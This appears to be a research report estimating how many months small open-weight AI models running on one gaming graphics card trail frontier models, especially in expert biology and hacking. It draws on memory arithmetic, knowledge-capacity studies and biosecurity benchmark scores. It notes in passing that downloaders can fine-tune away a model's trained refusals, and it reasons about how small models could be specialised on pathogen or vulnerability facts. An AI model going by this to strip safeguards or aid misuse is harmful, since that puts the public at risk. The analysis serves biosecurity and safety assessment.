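# How Far Small AI Models Lag Behind the Frontier in Biology and Hacking

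## Small models, open weights and how a lag is measured

A language model is a program that writes text and computer code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The most capable models at a given date are frontier models. Most of them are closed, meaning that people can use them only through the developer's own service. This lets the developer monitor what users ask for, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules of this sort are frontier-only safeguards, because they don't apply to models that developers publish as files for anyone to download.

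A skill that only closed models have tends to appear within months in an open-weight model that anyone can copy. This is welcome for most skills, but less so for autonomous hacking and for expert biology, which could help someone make a pathogen. The lag for a dangerous ability is the time between a frontier model gaining it and a model that no one can supervise gaining it too.

The size of the lag depends on which open-weight model is compared with the frontier. The largest need data-centre hardware, and companies that rent out such hardware can at least see who their customers are. Smaller ones can run on a home gaming computer, with no rental company involved. Most published estimates cover the large models, but readers can easily mistake them for estimates of the small ones.

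### What fits on one graphics card

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until its predictions improve. These numbers are called parameters or weights, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. An open-weight model, which can be any size, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, mentions that downloadable weights make fine-tuning possible, which is further training on material of the user's choice. Someone who downloads a model can therefore remove the habit of refusing that its developer trained into it.

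A small model is one that runs on a single consumer graphics card, the kind people buy for video games. The limit is memory, because a card works fast only with what it can hold. How much room the parameters take is a matter of multiplication:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly release models with 16 bits for each parameter. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters takes 32 × 16 ÷ 8 = 64 gigabytes, twice the 32 gigabytes of memory on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits by rounding its value. At 4 bits, the same model takes 16 gigabytes and fits in the card's memory.

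| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG AI Research) | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

Ordinary rounding of the weights cannot make the models at the bottom of the table small enough to run at home. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents that model as the first open one to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090 cards.

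The card's memory has to hold more than the model's parameters. The research group Epoch AI, which published the main estimate for consumer hardware in August 2025, allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter at 4 bits, slightly more than the formula gives. It added about 6.6 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte) for a cache that holds the text the model is working on, and 2 gibibytes for overheads. This leaves room for about 40 billion parameters on an RTX 5090, compared with about 27 billion on the RTX 4090, the previous top card. Some of the recent progress of "small" models therefore came from cards with more memory.

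That calculation assumes a working text of about 8,000 tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Models that reason at length before answering average up to 20,000 tokens of output, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache for that length takes 15 gibibytes. Redoing its calculation with the larger cache lowers the ceiling to roughly 25 billion parameters, which is too low for EXAONE 4.0 32B. There are ways to shrink the cache, but longer tasks leave less memory for the model itself.

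Rounding lowers a model's quality slightly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article by a hobbyist who compared what one machine could run at different dates, puts the loss at 1 to 3 points on Artificial Analysis' general index for a model at 4 bits, at a time when the best small model scored 46. The published scores come from full-precision copies on servers, so a home user gets slightly worse performance than those scores indicate.

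The same article describes a borderline case, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, far too many for a gaming card. A volunteer compressed it to 80.8 gigabytes, an average of about 2.3 bits per parameter, by rounding most of the parameters heavily and the sensitive ones hardly at all. The compressed version runs on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, the most expensive MacBook Pro on the market. At full precision the model scored 47, only one point above Qwen3.6 27B, which needs 15 gigabytes.

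Many large models are mixture-of-experts designs, which divide their parameters into groups, or experts, and use a routing step to pick a few of them for each token. GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters per token, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Using fewer parameters per token makes a model faster. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that on one Apple laptop chip, a 70-billion-parameter model without experts writes 8 to 12 tokens a second, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, writes 40 to 60. All the parameters still count against the card's memory limit, because any expert may be needed for the next token.

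Hardware explains what a small model can hold, but training does more to explain why small models have become so good. One especially important technique is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, from September 2024, scored 47 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same family and size that it had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1, and that model scored 62.

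### Two lags, and how to read one off

A lag is the difference between two dates at a fixed score. Let F(s) be the date on which the first frontier model reached a score s on some test, O(s) the date for the first open-weight model of any size, and S(s) the date for the first small model. Then:

open-weight lag = O(s) − F(s)

small-model lag = S(s) − F(s)

Small downloadable models are also open-weight models, so S(s) cannot come before O(s), and the small-model lag is always at least as long as the open-weight lag. The difference between the two lags has to be measured and may vary from one ability to another.

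For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, released on July 15, 2025, scored 74 on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1, released on December 5, 2024, had scored 75, and no earlier frontier model in the data had scored above 62. At a score of 74, F is therefore December 5, 2024 and S is July 15, 2025, so the small-model lag is 222 days, or a little over seven months.

The measured lag depends heavily on which score is fixed, and one point on GPQA Diamond is only about two questions. At a score of 75, the full lag could not yet be calculated, because no small model in the data had reached 75 by the middle of August 2025. It was already over eight months and still growing. At a score of 62, the lag falls to 132 days, from o1-mini in September 2024 to DeepSeek's distilled model in January 2025. Because a single pair of models can support almost any conclusion, the published estimates average over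 many pairs.

### The lags for general ability

To estimate the average lag on each of four measures, Epoch AI drew one straight trend line through the best frontier scores over time and another through the best scores of models that fit on a gaming graphics card, then measured the distance in time between the lines. The gap was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on the broader knowledge test MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on Artificial Analysis' index and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. The headline range of 6 to 12 months comes from these four gaps.

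Those four estimates are not fully independent, because the index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro and was therefore bound to show a similar lag. Small models were about seven months behind on exam-style tests and about a year behind in users' opinion. They were also catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the frontier.

The estimate is now well over a year old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its work that runs to late October 2026, contains no newer one for consumer cards. Other figures allow a rough check. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* reported that two small models had matched OpenAI's GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, on the company's general index. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, level with GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored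 39, level with GPT-5 at low effort. Gemma 4 came out on April 2, 2026, almost eight months after GPT-5, but the Qwen model was probably first. Epoch AI's data date a related Qwen model to February 25, 2026. If the 27-billion-parameter version came out at about the same time, the lag was about six and a half months, near the lower end of the old range. The lag would be longer if a frontier model before GPT-5 had already reached that score.

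Open-weight models lag less when models of any size are counted. In May 2026 Epoch AI put their average lag at four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. It measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind the index, which places each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better.

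"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the model it was compared with in at least 5 percent of them. When the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

The method starts from an open-weight model and looks back to the first closed model that scored higher. Measuring how long a safeguard lasts requires starting from the frontier model and looking forward, and the two results can differ. GPT-5 has an index score of 150.0. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point of it on April 7, 2026, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed it on April 20 with 151.6, so the lag looking forward from GPT-5 was about eight months. Looking back from Kimi K2.6 gives a lag of five months, because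 the first closed model to score above 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, which Kimi K2.6 had not equalled. Frontier scores rise in steps, so looking back can treat an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed model that still scores higher. The error margins on these scores run to several points, so the example proves little about GPT-5 in particular, but the bias is general and makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

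The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), also counts back from each model's release. It uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which scores models from several years on one scale. The lag is the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded the open-weight model's score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on December 1.

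An open-weight model's lag is smallest at release, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo 177. Among earlier flagships, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker by yaroslavvb that uses Artificial Analysis' other index, shows the gap peaking at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then narrowing to between two and three and a half months. The flagships in these comparisons are mostly far too big to run on a gaming graphics card.

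Raschka's dates do, however, give a minimum lag for small models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Nanbeige4.3-33B first among models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, with a score of 306 on the same Progress Index. Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 on June 9, so some closed model had reached 306 by then. Unless a better small model appeared in the last days of November, the best one was at least 177 days, or nearly six months, behind on December 3, and the lag could be considerably longer. It scored 62 points below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2 at 368, which is twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's 31-point gap.

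### Reasons to distrust a short lag

Epoch AI warns that its consumer-card estimate may somewhat understate the lag in real use, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Its May 2026 study of open-weight models similarly notes that they tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, which nobody can practise for. Both that study and Raschka add that closed developers may hold back their strongest models. If they do, the frontier reached a given level earlier than the date used to calculate the lag, and the true lag is longer still.

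A lag is only meaningful when both dates refer to the same version of the same test. In August 2026, Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out that Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model, the best small model of that summer, was one point behind GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion. The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 that month (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis later replaced many of the tests in the index with harder ones, and its *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the unchanged model a score of 20. Raschka cautions in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

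### Does one lag fit every ability?

An average over many tests can hide large differences between them. Gemma 4 31B equalled GPT-5 at low reasoning effort overall. In Artificial Analysis' results, it scored higher on hard command-line tasks, with 36 percent against 27. But on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall and deducts marks for wrong answers, it scored −45 against −10. Qwen3.5 27B, the other small model in that comparison, scored −42, and the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30. More reasoning effort did not make up the difference.

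The lag for large open-weight models also varies by field. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, compared with its figure of four months for general ability.

These results suggest a hypothesis about which kinds of misuse small models will be able to help with first. Help with scripts and ordinary code should come early, because it relies on procedures that recur throughout the training material. Expert biology should come late, because it draws on many rarely repeated facts, which take parameters to store. Long attacks on computer networks should also come late, because mistakes add up over many steps and the growing record of the work takes up memory on the graphics card that the model also needs. The hypothesis is wrong if small models pass expert biology tests, or complete whole attacks, as soon after frontier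 models as they pass general exams. In that case, 6 to 12 months is roughly the warning time for the dangerous abilities too.

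## Why facts take up more of a model than procedures

A small model like Gemma 4 31B can match GPT-5 overall and still fall far behind it on factual recall. A plausible reason is limited storage. Unless a model can look things up, everything it recalls has to come from its parameters, which also have to hold grammar, arithmetic, programming and whatever else the model does. A small model has less room for all of this, and facts take up a lot of space.

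### How many bits a parameter holds

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a university is equally likely to have opened in any of about 500 years, specifying the right one takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Counting the bits in real training text is nearly impossible because nobody knows how much of a web page is fact. To avoid this problem, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on text about invented people.

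Each person had a pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Allen-Zhu and Li drew these at random from lists of known length, so they could calculate exactly how much information a biography held, leaving aside the name:

bits per person = log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6

They generated up to 20 million biographies in varied wording and trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters only on these. They used the probability each trained model gave to the correct answers to calculate how many bits it had learned, then divided that by its parameter count. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, the best ratio was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes and shapes, and no model exceeded 2.3. After practising on questions about half of the people, the models could also answer questions about the other half, so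 they could do more than recite the biographies.

Two bits per parameter is close to a best case. With 100 presentations of each fact instead of 1,000, the ratio fell to about 1. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits, the usual setting for home use, cut the ratio to 0.7. The 0.7 figure may be too low for current releases, because it comes from one rounding method applied after training. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need to be trained with the rounding built in.

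A mixture-of-experts model's capacity to store facts depends on its total parameter count. A version with 32 experts used only 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token, but its capacity fell by only a factor of 1.3. If the same holds for GLM-5, it can store facts in most of its parameters, not just the few it uses for each token.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation with random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits with no pattern to learn. Small GPT-style models were trained on larger and larger sets of strings until the amount they memorised levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and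 a different family of models, and reports about 0.8 bits per parameter.

The published constants therefore differ by a factor of more than four, and they all come from models far smaller than the ones people use. They still give a sense of how much knowledge a model can hold at different numbers of bits per parameter:

| Parameters | At 0.7 bits | At 2 bits | At 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.7 GB | 2 GB | 3.6 GB |
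| 32 billion | 2.8 GB | 8 GB | 14.4 GB |
| 1 trillion | 88 GB | 250 GB | 450 GB |

The uncertainty about the constant matters less for comparisons between models, because a trillion-parameter model can store about 31 times as much as a 32-billion-parameter model whichever column is right.

### Why rare facts go first

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words in all, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes. An 8-billion-parameter model, with a capacity of 2 gigabytes, ought to have space for all of it. Real models of that size fall well short, because the web contains a great deal besides encyclopedias and textbooks, and ordinary training does not sort the valuable facts from the rest. Whether a model retains a fact depends heavily on how often that fact appears in the training data.

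Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured this with scholarly references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from subjects with millions of papers to some with fewer than 50, and used an automated system to check whether the references were real. For 16 models without experts, between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, one formula accounted for 60 percent of the variation in quality:

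quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three symbols are constants fitted to the data.

The proposed mechanism is interference. A model stores far more concepts than it has independent directions, so the stored patterns overlap, and retrieving one picks up noise from the others. The typical overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for facts. The model can recall a fact only if the fact's signal, which grows with repetition in training, rises above that noise. Shrinking the model raises the noise for every fact, so rare facts are lost while common ones remain strong enough to recall. Smith and colleagues present this as an account that fits their data, and other mechanisms could produce the same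 curve.

A larger model can compensate for a large shortage of papers on a topic. In the Llama family, ten times as many parameters added about 0.22 to the quality score, while ten times as many papers on a topic added about 0.08 across all the families. At those rates, a model ten times larger would do as well on one topic as the smaller model does on a topic with about 600 times as many papers. At the bottom of the range, quality no longer declines gradually. Qwen3-8B scored 0.05, and models at that level tend to fill in a template with invented references instead of getting details of real ones slightly wrong.

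A wrong answer does not prove the fact is missing, however. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the answer and had it complete the statement. To test recall, they asked about the same fact in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first, most often rare facts. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

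For frontier models, then, storage is no longer the main difficulty, at least for facts prominent enough to appear in Wikipedia. Storage is more of a problem for small models. Across the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested, larger size mainly improved storage and did not necessarily improve recall, as one would expect if the smaller models lack the capacity to store more facts.

### What makes a procedure cheap

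Multiplication shows the difference. There are about 40 million distinct pairs of four-digit numbers, and each product takes up to 27 bits to store. A model that stored every product would need about 1.1 billion bits, or more than half a billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Long multiplication can be explained in a paragraph, and it gives all of these products as well as those of longer numbers.

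Training pushes models to save space in this way. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random strings, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With still more text, they memorised less of each passage and began to do better on text they had never seen. One explanation is that a model with no room left for separate items has to use what the items have in common. Different uses of a procedure have a lot in common, while facts such as the founding dates of two museums have almost nothing in common.

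Developers can also teach a model a procedure through repeated practice. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many maths or coding problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. Practice on one set of problems helps the model solve others, and there is a practically endless supply of new problems.

Answers to quiz questions can also be checked automatically. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, improved answers on several other factual tests. Training on one set of trivia questions is unlikely to teach the answers to another, so the training most likely improved recall of facts already stored in the parameters. A small model could benefit too, but only on questions about facts it has stored.

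With a fixed budget of computation, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) calls a skill capacity-hungry if it does best with a larger model than the one that is best on average, and data-hungry if it does best with a smaller model and more text. If recall of rare facts is capacity-hungry and reasoning is not, several years of better training should have made small models much better at reasoning but barely changed their recall.

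### Better reasoning without more facts

The best evidence on this comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026), which tried to infer the parameter counts of closed models from how many obscure facts they could recall, since developers seldom disclose those counts. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, many of them about the founding years of little-known institutions or the work of individual computer scientists. Among 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Letting a model reason before it answered added 2 points on average, and nothing in the most obscure tier.

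The size estimates for closed models were sensitive to errors in the questions and scoring. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or wrong, and that the code included a scoring rule that contradicted the original paper's description and raised the scores of small models. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from almost 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and changed the scoring. The revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

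The finding relevant here held up much better. Li calculated how much scores improved per month among models of the same size, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. He did the same for four well-known tests, using developers' published scores.

| Test | Models | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |
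| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (its easier predecessor) | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

Neither of the bottom two figures is distinguishable from zero. Others have reported that general ability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If recall had followed that trend, the obscure-fact scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC refitted the first version of the analysis with separate allowances for each developer and each model family, without the reasoning variants, and under both scoring rules. The monthly change was always within 0.4 points of zero.

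This comparison uses released models rather than a controlled experiment, so part of the contrast may come from where developers put their effort. They have reasons to tune for GPQA Diamond but none to tune for the founding years of obscure museums. The SimpleQA result is also based on only ten models. But the two factual tests agree, and the contrast is too large to explain easily by tuning alone.

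On Li's scale, a 32-billion-parameter model should score about 24 points below one with a trillion. On a test where small models gain 2 points a month, they make up that gap in a year. At 0.13 points a month, it would take 15 years, or six at the upper end of the margin of error. These figures are not forecasts, but they do mean that the published lags of 6 to 12 months cannot apply to obscure facts in general. Epoch AI's figure of 7.4 months comes from GPQA Diamond, the test in the table on which models of a given size have improved fastest. Although some of the test's questions are about biology, the figure is weak evidence of how soon a small model will match a large one on specialist knowledge.

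### How much room one field needs

The argument so far is about facts in general. Someone with a single purpose needs only the facts of one field, and those may take up very little of a small model. Suppose that a narrow field consists of 50,000 papers, that each adds 100 facts found nowhere else, and that a fact takes 50 bits, slightly more than a whole invented biography without the name:

50,000 × 100 × 50 = 250 million bits

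At 2 bits per parameter, this takes 125 million parameters, which is 1.6 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4 percent of a 32-billion-parameter one. A second method gives a similar answer. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks works out to no more than about 0.7 bits per word, so 50,000 papers of 5,000 words each would contain about 170 million bits.

The assumptions are guesses, but they can be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If there were ten times as many facts, and 4-bit rounding limited storage to 0.7 bits per parameter, storing the field's facts would take about 3.6 billion parameters. That is 45 percent of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity, which is a serious burden, and 11 percent of the larger model's.

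Limited capacity can therefore explain why general-purpose small models lag in specialist knowledge, but it does not show that a specialised small model must lag too. Allen-Zhu and Li ran a version of their experiment in which seven-eighths of the training text described people who hardly ever came up again. The capacity left for useful facts, which the models saw 100 times each, fell by a factor of 20. When the models saw each useful fact 1,000 times, the capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 presentations to a factor of 2. Specialist facts in ordinary web text are similarly few, rarely repeated and unmarked, but a developer who wants a model to learn them can repeat, rewrite and label them.

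Showing a model 250 million words a thousand times amounts to 250 billion words of training, and academic groups already train small models on that scale. In *BioMatrix*, Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on another 304 billion tokens of general and scientific text and data on molecules and proteins. After further tuning on particular tasks, the models were the best or competitive on 77 of 80 tests, such as matching molecules with written descriptions and predicting how molecules and proteins interact. This shows that specialised training can make very small models perform well in part of biology. It is weaker evidence about how well such training teaches facts, because most of these tasks involve patterns in sequences and structures, and Pei and colleagues did not test recall of laboratory knowledge or anything to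 do with misuse.

Facts can also be kept outside the model. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on anonymised text so that they would learn to answer from supplied documents without storing facts. This lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on LAMA, a test of recalled facts, from 34.7 to 3.9. When given a passage to read, however, the models were better than ordinary ones at judging how likely their answers were to be right, with average calibration error down from 0.128 to 0.091. Reading a text and storing its contents are at least partly separate abilities, and a gaming computer has plenty of disk space for a library of documents. The user still has to find the right documents, and a small model may lack the background knowledge to make sense of them.

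### How much of hacking is knowledge?

Biology and hacking both require facts and procedures, but much of hacking is procedural. Following data through a program and reasoning about what an unexpected input will do are skills that carry over from one piece of software to another. A computer can often check the result without human help, which makes these skills easy to practise.

But hackers also need to know facts about particular software, such as how a certain version behaves and which of its flaws are already known. For three years, Li and some colleagues asked each new model about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but made up the names of its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list 19 real ones from a single year, and in April 2026 three large models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.6, could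 name challenges from several years. These answers show that the largest models have learned specialised facts about hacking, though they don't show whether the models could win the contest.

The total amount of such knowledge may be small. If there are 300,000 publicly known software flaws and the essentials of each take 200 bits, the whole list comes to 60 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that would fill about 30 million parameters, or a tenth of a percent of a 32-billion-parameter model. The more likely obstacle is again how rarely some facts appear in the training data. Li's results suggest that recall depends on how many documents state a particular fact, and popular software is covered in manuals, tutorials and years of forum discussions. A small general-purpose model would therefore probably come closer to the frontier on widely used open-source programs than on obscure industrial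 equipment. This is an inference from studies of recall, none of which tested hacking.

Hacking also offers more ways to work around a missing fact than laboratory biology does. A model can read the code of open-source software, or run a program and see what happens. Even the largest models have not stored flaws discovered after their training ended, so they have to look them up or rediscover them. Limited room for facts should therefore hold small models back less in hacking than in biology, although errors that build up over long attacks may hold them back more.

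## Biology and virology test scores by model size

If limited storage holds small models back in specialist biology, they should score lower than large models on biology tests, and the gap should be widest on questions that require the rarest knowledge. Companies and independent testers have run dozens of large models on such tests but published very few results for small ones. The most useful evidence is Meta's comparison of one 32-billion-parameter model with three much larger ones.

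### What the tests cover

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is the easiest of the commonly used tests. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), its 1,273 multiple-choice questions cover biological systems, pathogens and biotechnology. They are a proxy because they test knowledge close to what a weapons maker would need but leave out anything too sensitive to publish. Each question has four options, one of them correct, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

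The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory work. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety developed its 322 questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The questions concern experiments that failed or gave unclear results, and about two-thirds of them need an image. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test focuses on such problems because virologists learn much of their craft from colleagues, and exam-style questions miss that knowledge. The test leaves out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

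SecureBio has since built two similar text-only tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on laboratory work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Each question in the VCT, MBCT and HPCT comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With n statements there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible selections, so a random guess has a 1 in 15 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,023 chance with ten.

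World-Class Biology (WCB) is meant to test knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Its 96 questions describe research situations, and the model answers in free text. A grader checks each answer against a list of points it must contain and errors it must avoid. SecureBio doesn't publish the questions in WCB, the MBCT or the HPCT, which makes it hard for developers to train models for these tests.

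| Test | Questions | Form of answer | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | One of four options | None given |
| MBCT | 200 | All correct statements | 33% |
| VCT | 322 | All correct statements | 22% |
| HPCT | 100 | All correct statements | 31% |
| WCB | 96 | Free text | 14% |

The experts mostly answered questions in their own specialties, and those who took the VCT could use the internet. Their scores look low partly because of the all-or-nothing marking. Suppose that someone judges each statement correctly with probability p, and that the judgements are independent of each other. Then:

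score = pⁿ

With six statements per question, the formula implies that the virologists, who scored 22 percent, judged about 78 percent of individual statements correctly. A model that scores 61 percent would be right about 92 percent of them. This is a simplification because the formula treats the judgements as independent, and some questions are hard throughout, but it shows how this kind of marking widens the gaps between test-takers.

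### A small model against three large ones

Meta's Code World Model (CWM) has 32 billion parameters, so it fits on a single gaming graphics card when stored at 4 bits per parameter. Meta trained it to write and reason about code, and tested it on biology only to decide whether it was safe to release. Meta compared it with three open-weight models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which was also built for programming. The VCT figures below come from the 101 questions that don't need an image.

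| Model | Parameters | WMDP-Bio | MBCT | HPCT | VCT, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 32 billion | 78.1 | 32.7 | 31.2 | 23.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 86.3 | 47.4 | 48.1 | 40.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 400 billion | 86.4 | 41.8 | 39.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 83.2 | 38.5 | 33.2 | 25.7 |
| Human experts | | | 33.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 |

The margins of error are about 2 points on WMDP-Bio and 6 to 9 points on the other tests.

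CWM, the smallest model, came last on all four tests, as the storage argument predicts. But the other three models' scores were only weakly related to their size. Qwen3-Coder, the largest, has four times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b but scored 15 points lower on the VCT.

CWM and Qwen3-Coder are perhaps the fairest pair to compare, since both were developed for programming. Qwen3-Coder has 15 times as many parameters and scored 5.1 points higher on WMDP-Bio, 5.8 on the MBCT, 2.0 on the HPCT and 1.9 on the VCT. Only the WMDP-Bio difference is clearly larger than the margins of error. On Li's obscure-fact questions, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points, so a 15-fold increase would add about 19.

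Training seems to explain more of the spread in scores than size does. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting, while Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick are not reasoning models and answer more or less directly. Reasoning probably helps with troubleshooting. When the know-how is seldom written down, a model can't have memorised it and has to infer the answer from how the methods work.

CWM scored within 2 points of the expert reference on all three SecureBio tests, although nobody had trained it to be good at biology. By this measure, a model that runs on one gaming graphics card already answers such questions about as well as a typical expert, however far it lags behind the frontier.

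Comparing four models from three developers can't isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in other ways too. A better comparison would use several sizes from one family, such as Qwen3, Gemma or gpt-oss, which comes in 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions. No such series of VCT scores has been found. Pei and colleagues trained their biology model BioMatrix at 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and found that the larger version did better on some kinds of task but not on others. But that comparison covers only two sizes, and none of its 80 tasks, which include designing a molecule to match a description and predicting how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, tests knowledge of laboratory work with viruses.

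### Whether rarer knowledge is harder on small models

In Meta's results, CWM was 8 points behind gpt-oss-120b on WMDP-Bio and 17 points behind on two harder tests, the VCT and the HPCT. Much of the increase in the gap probably comes from how the tests are marked rather than their difficulty.

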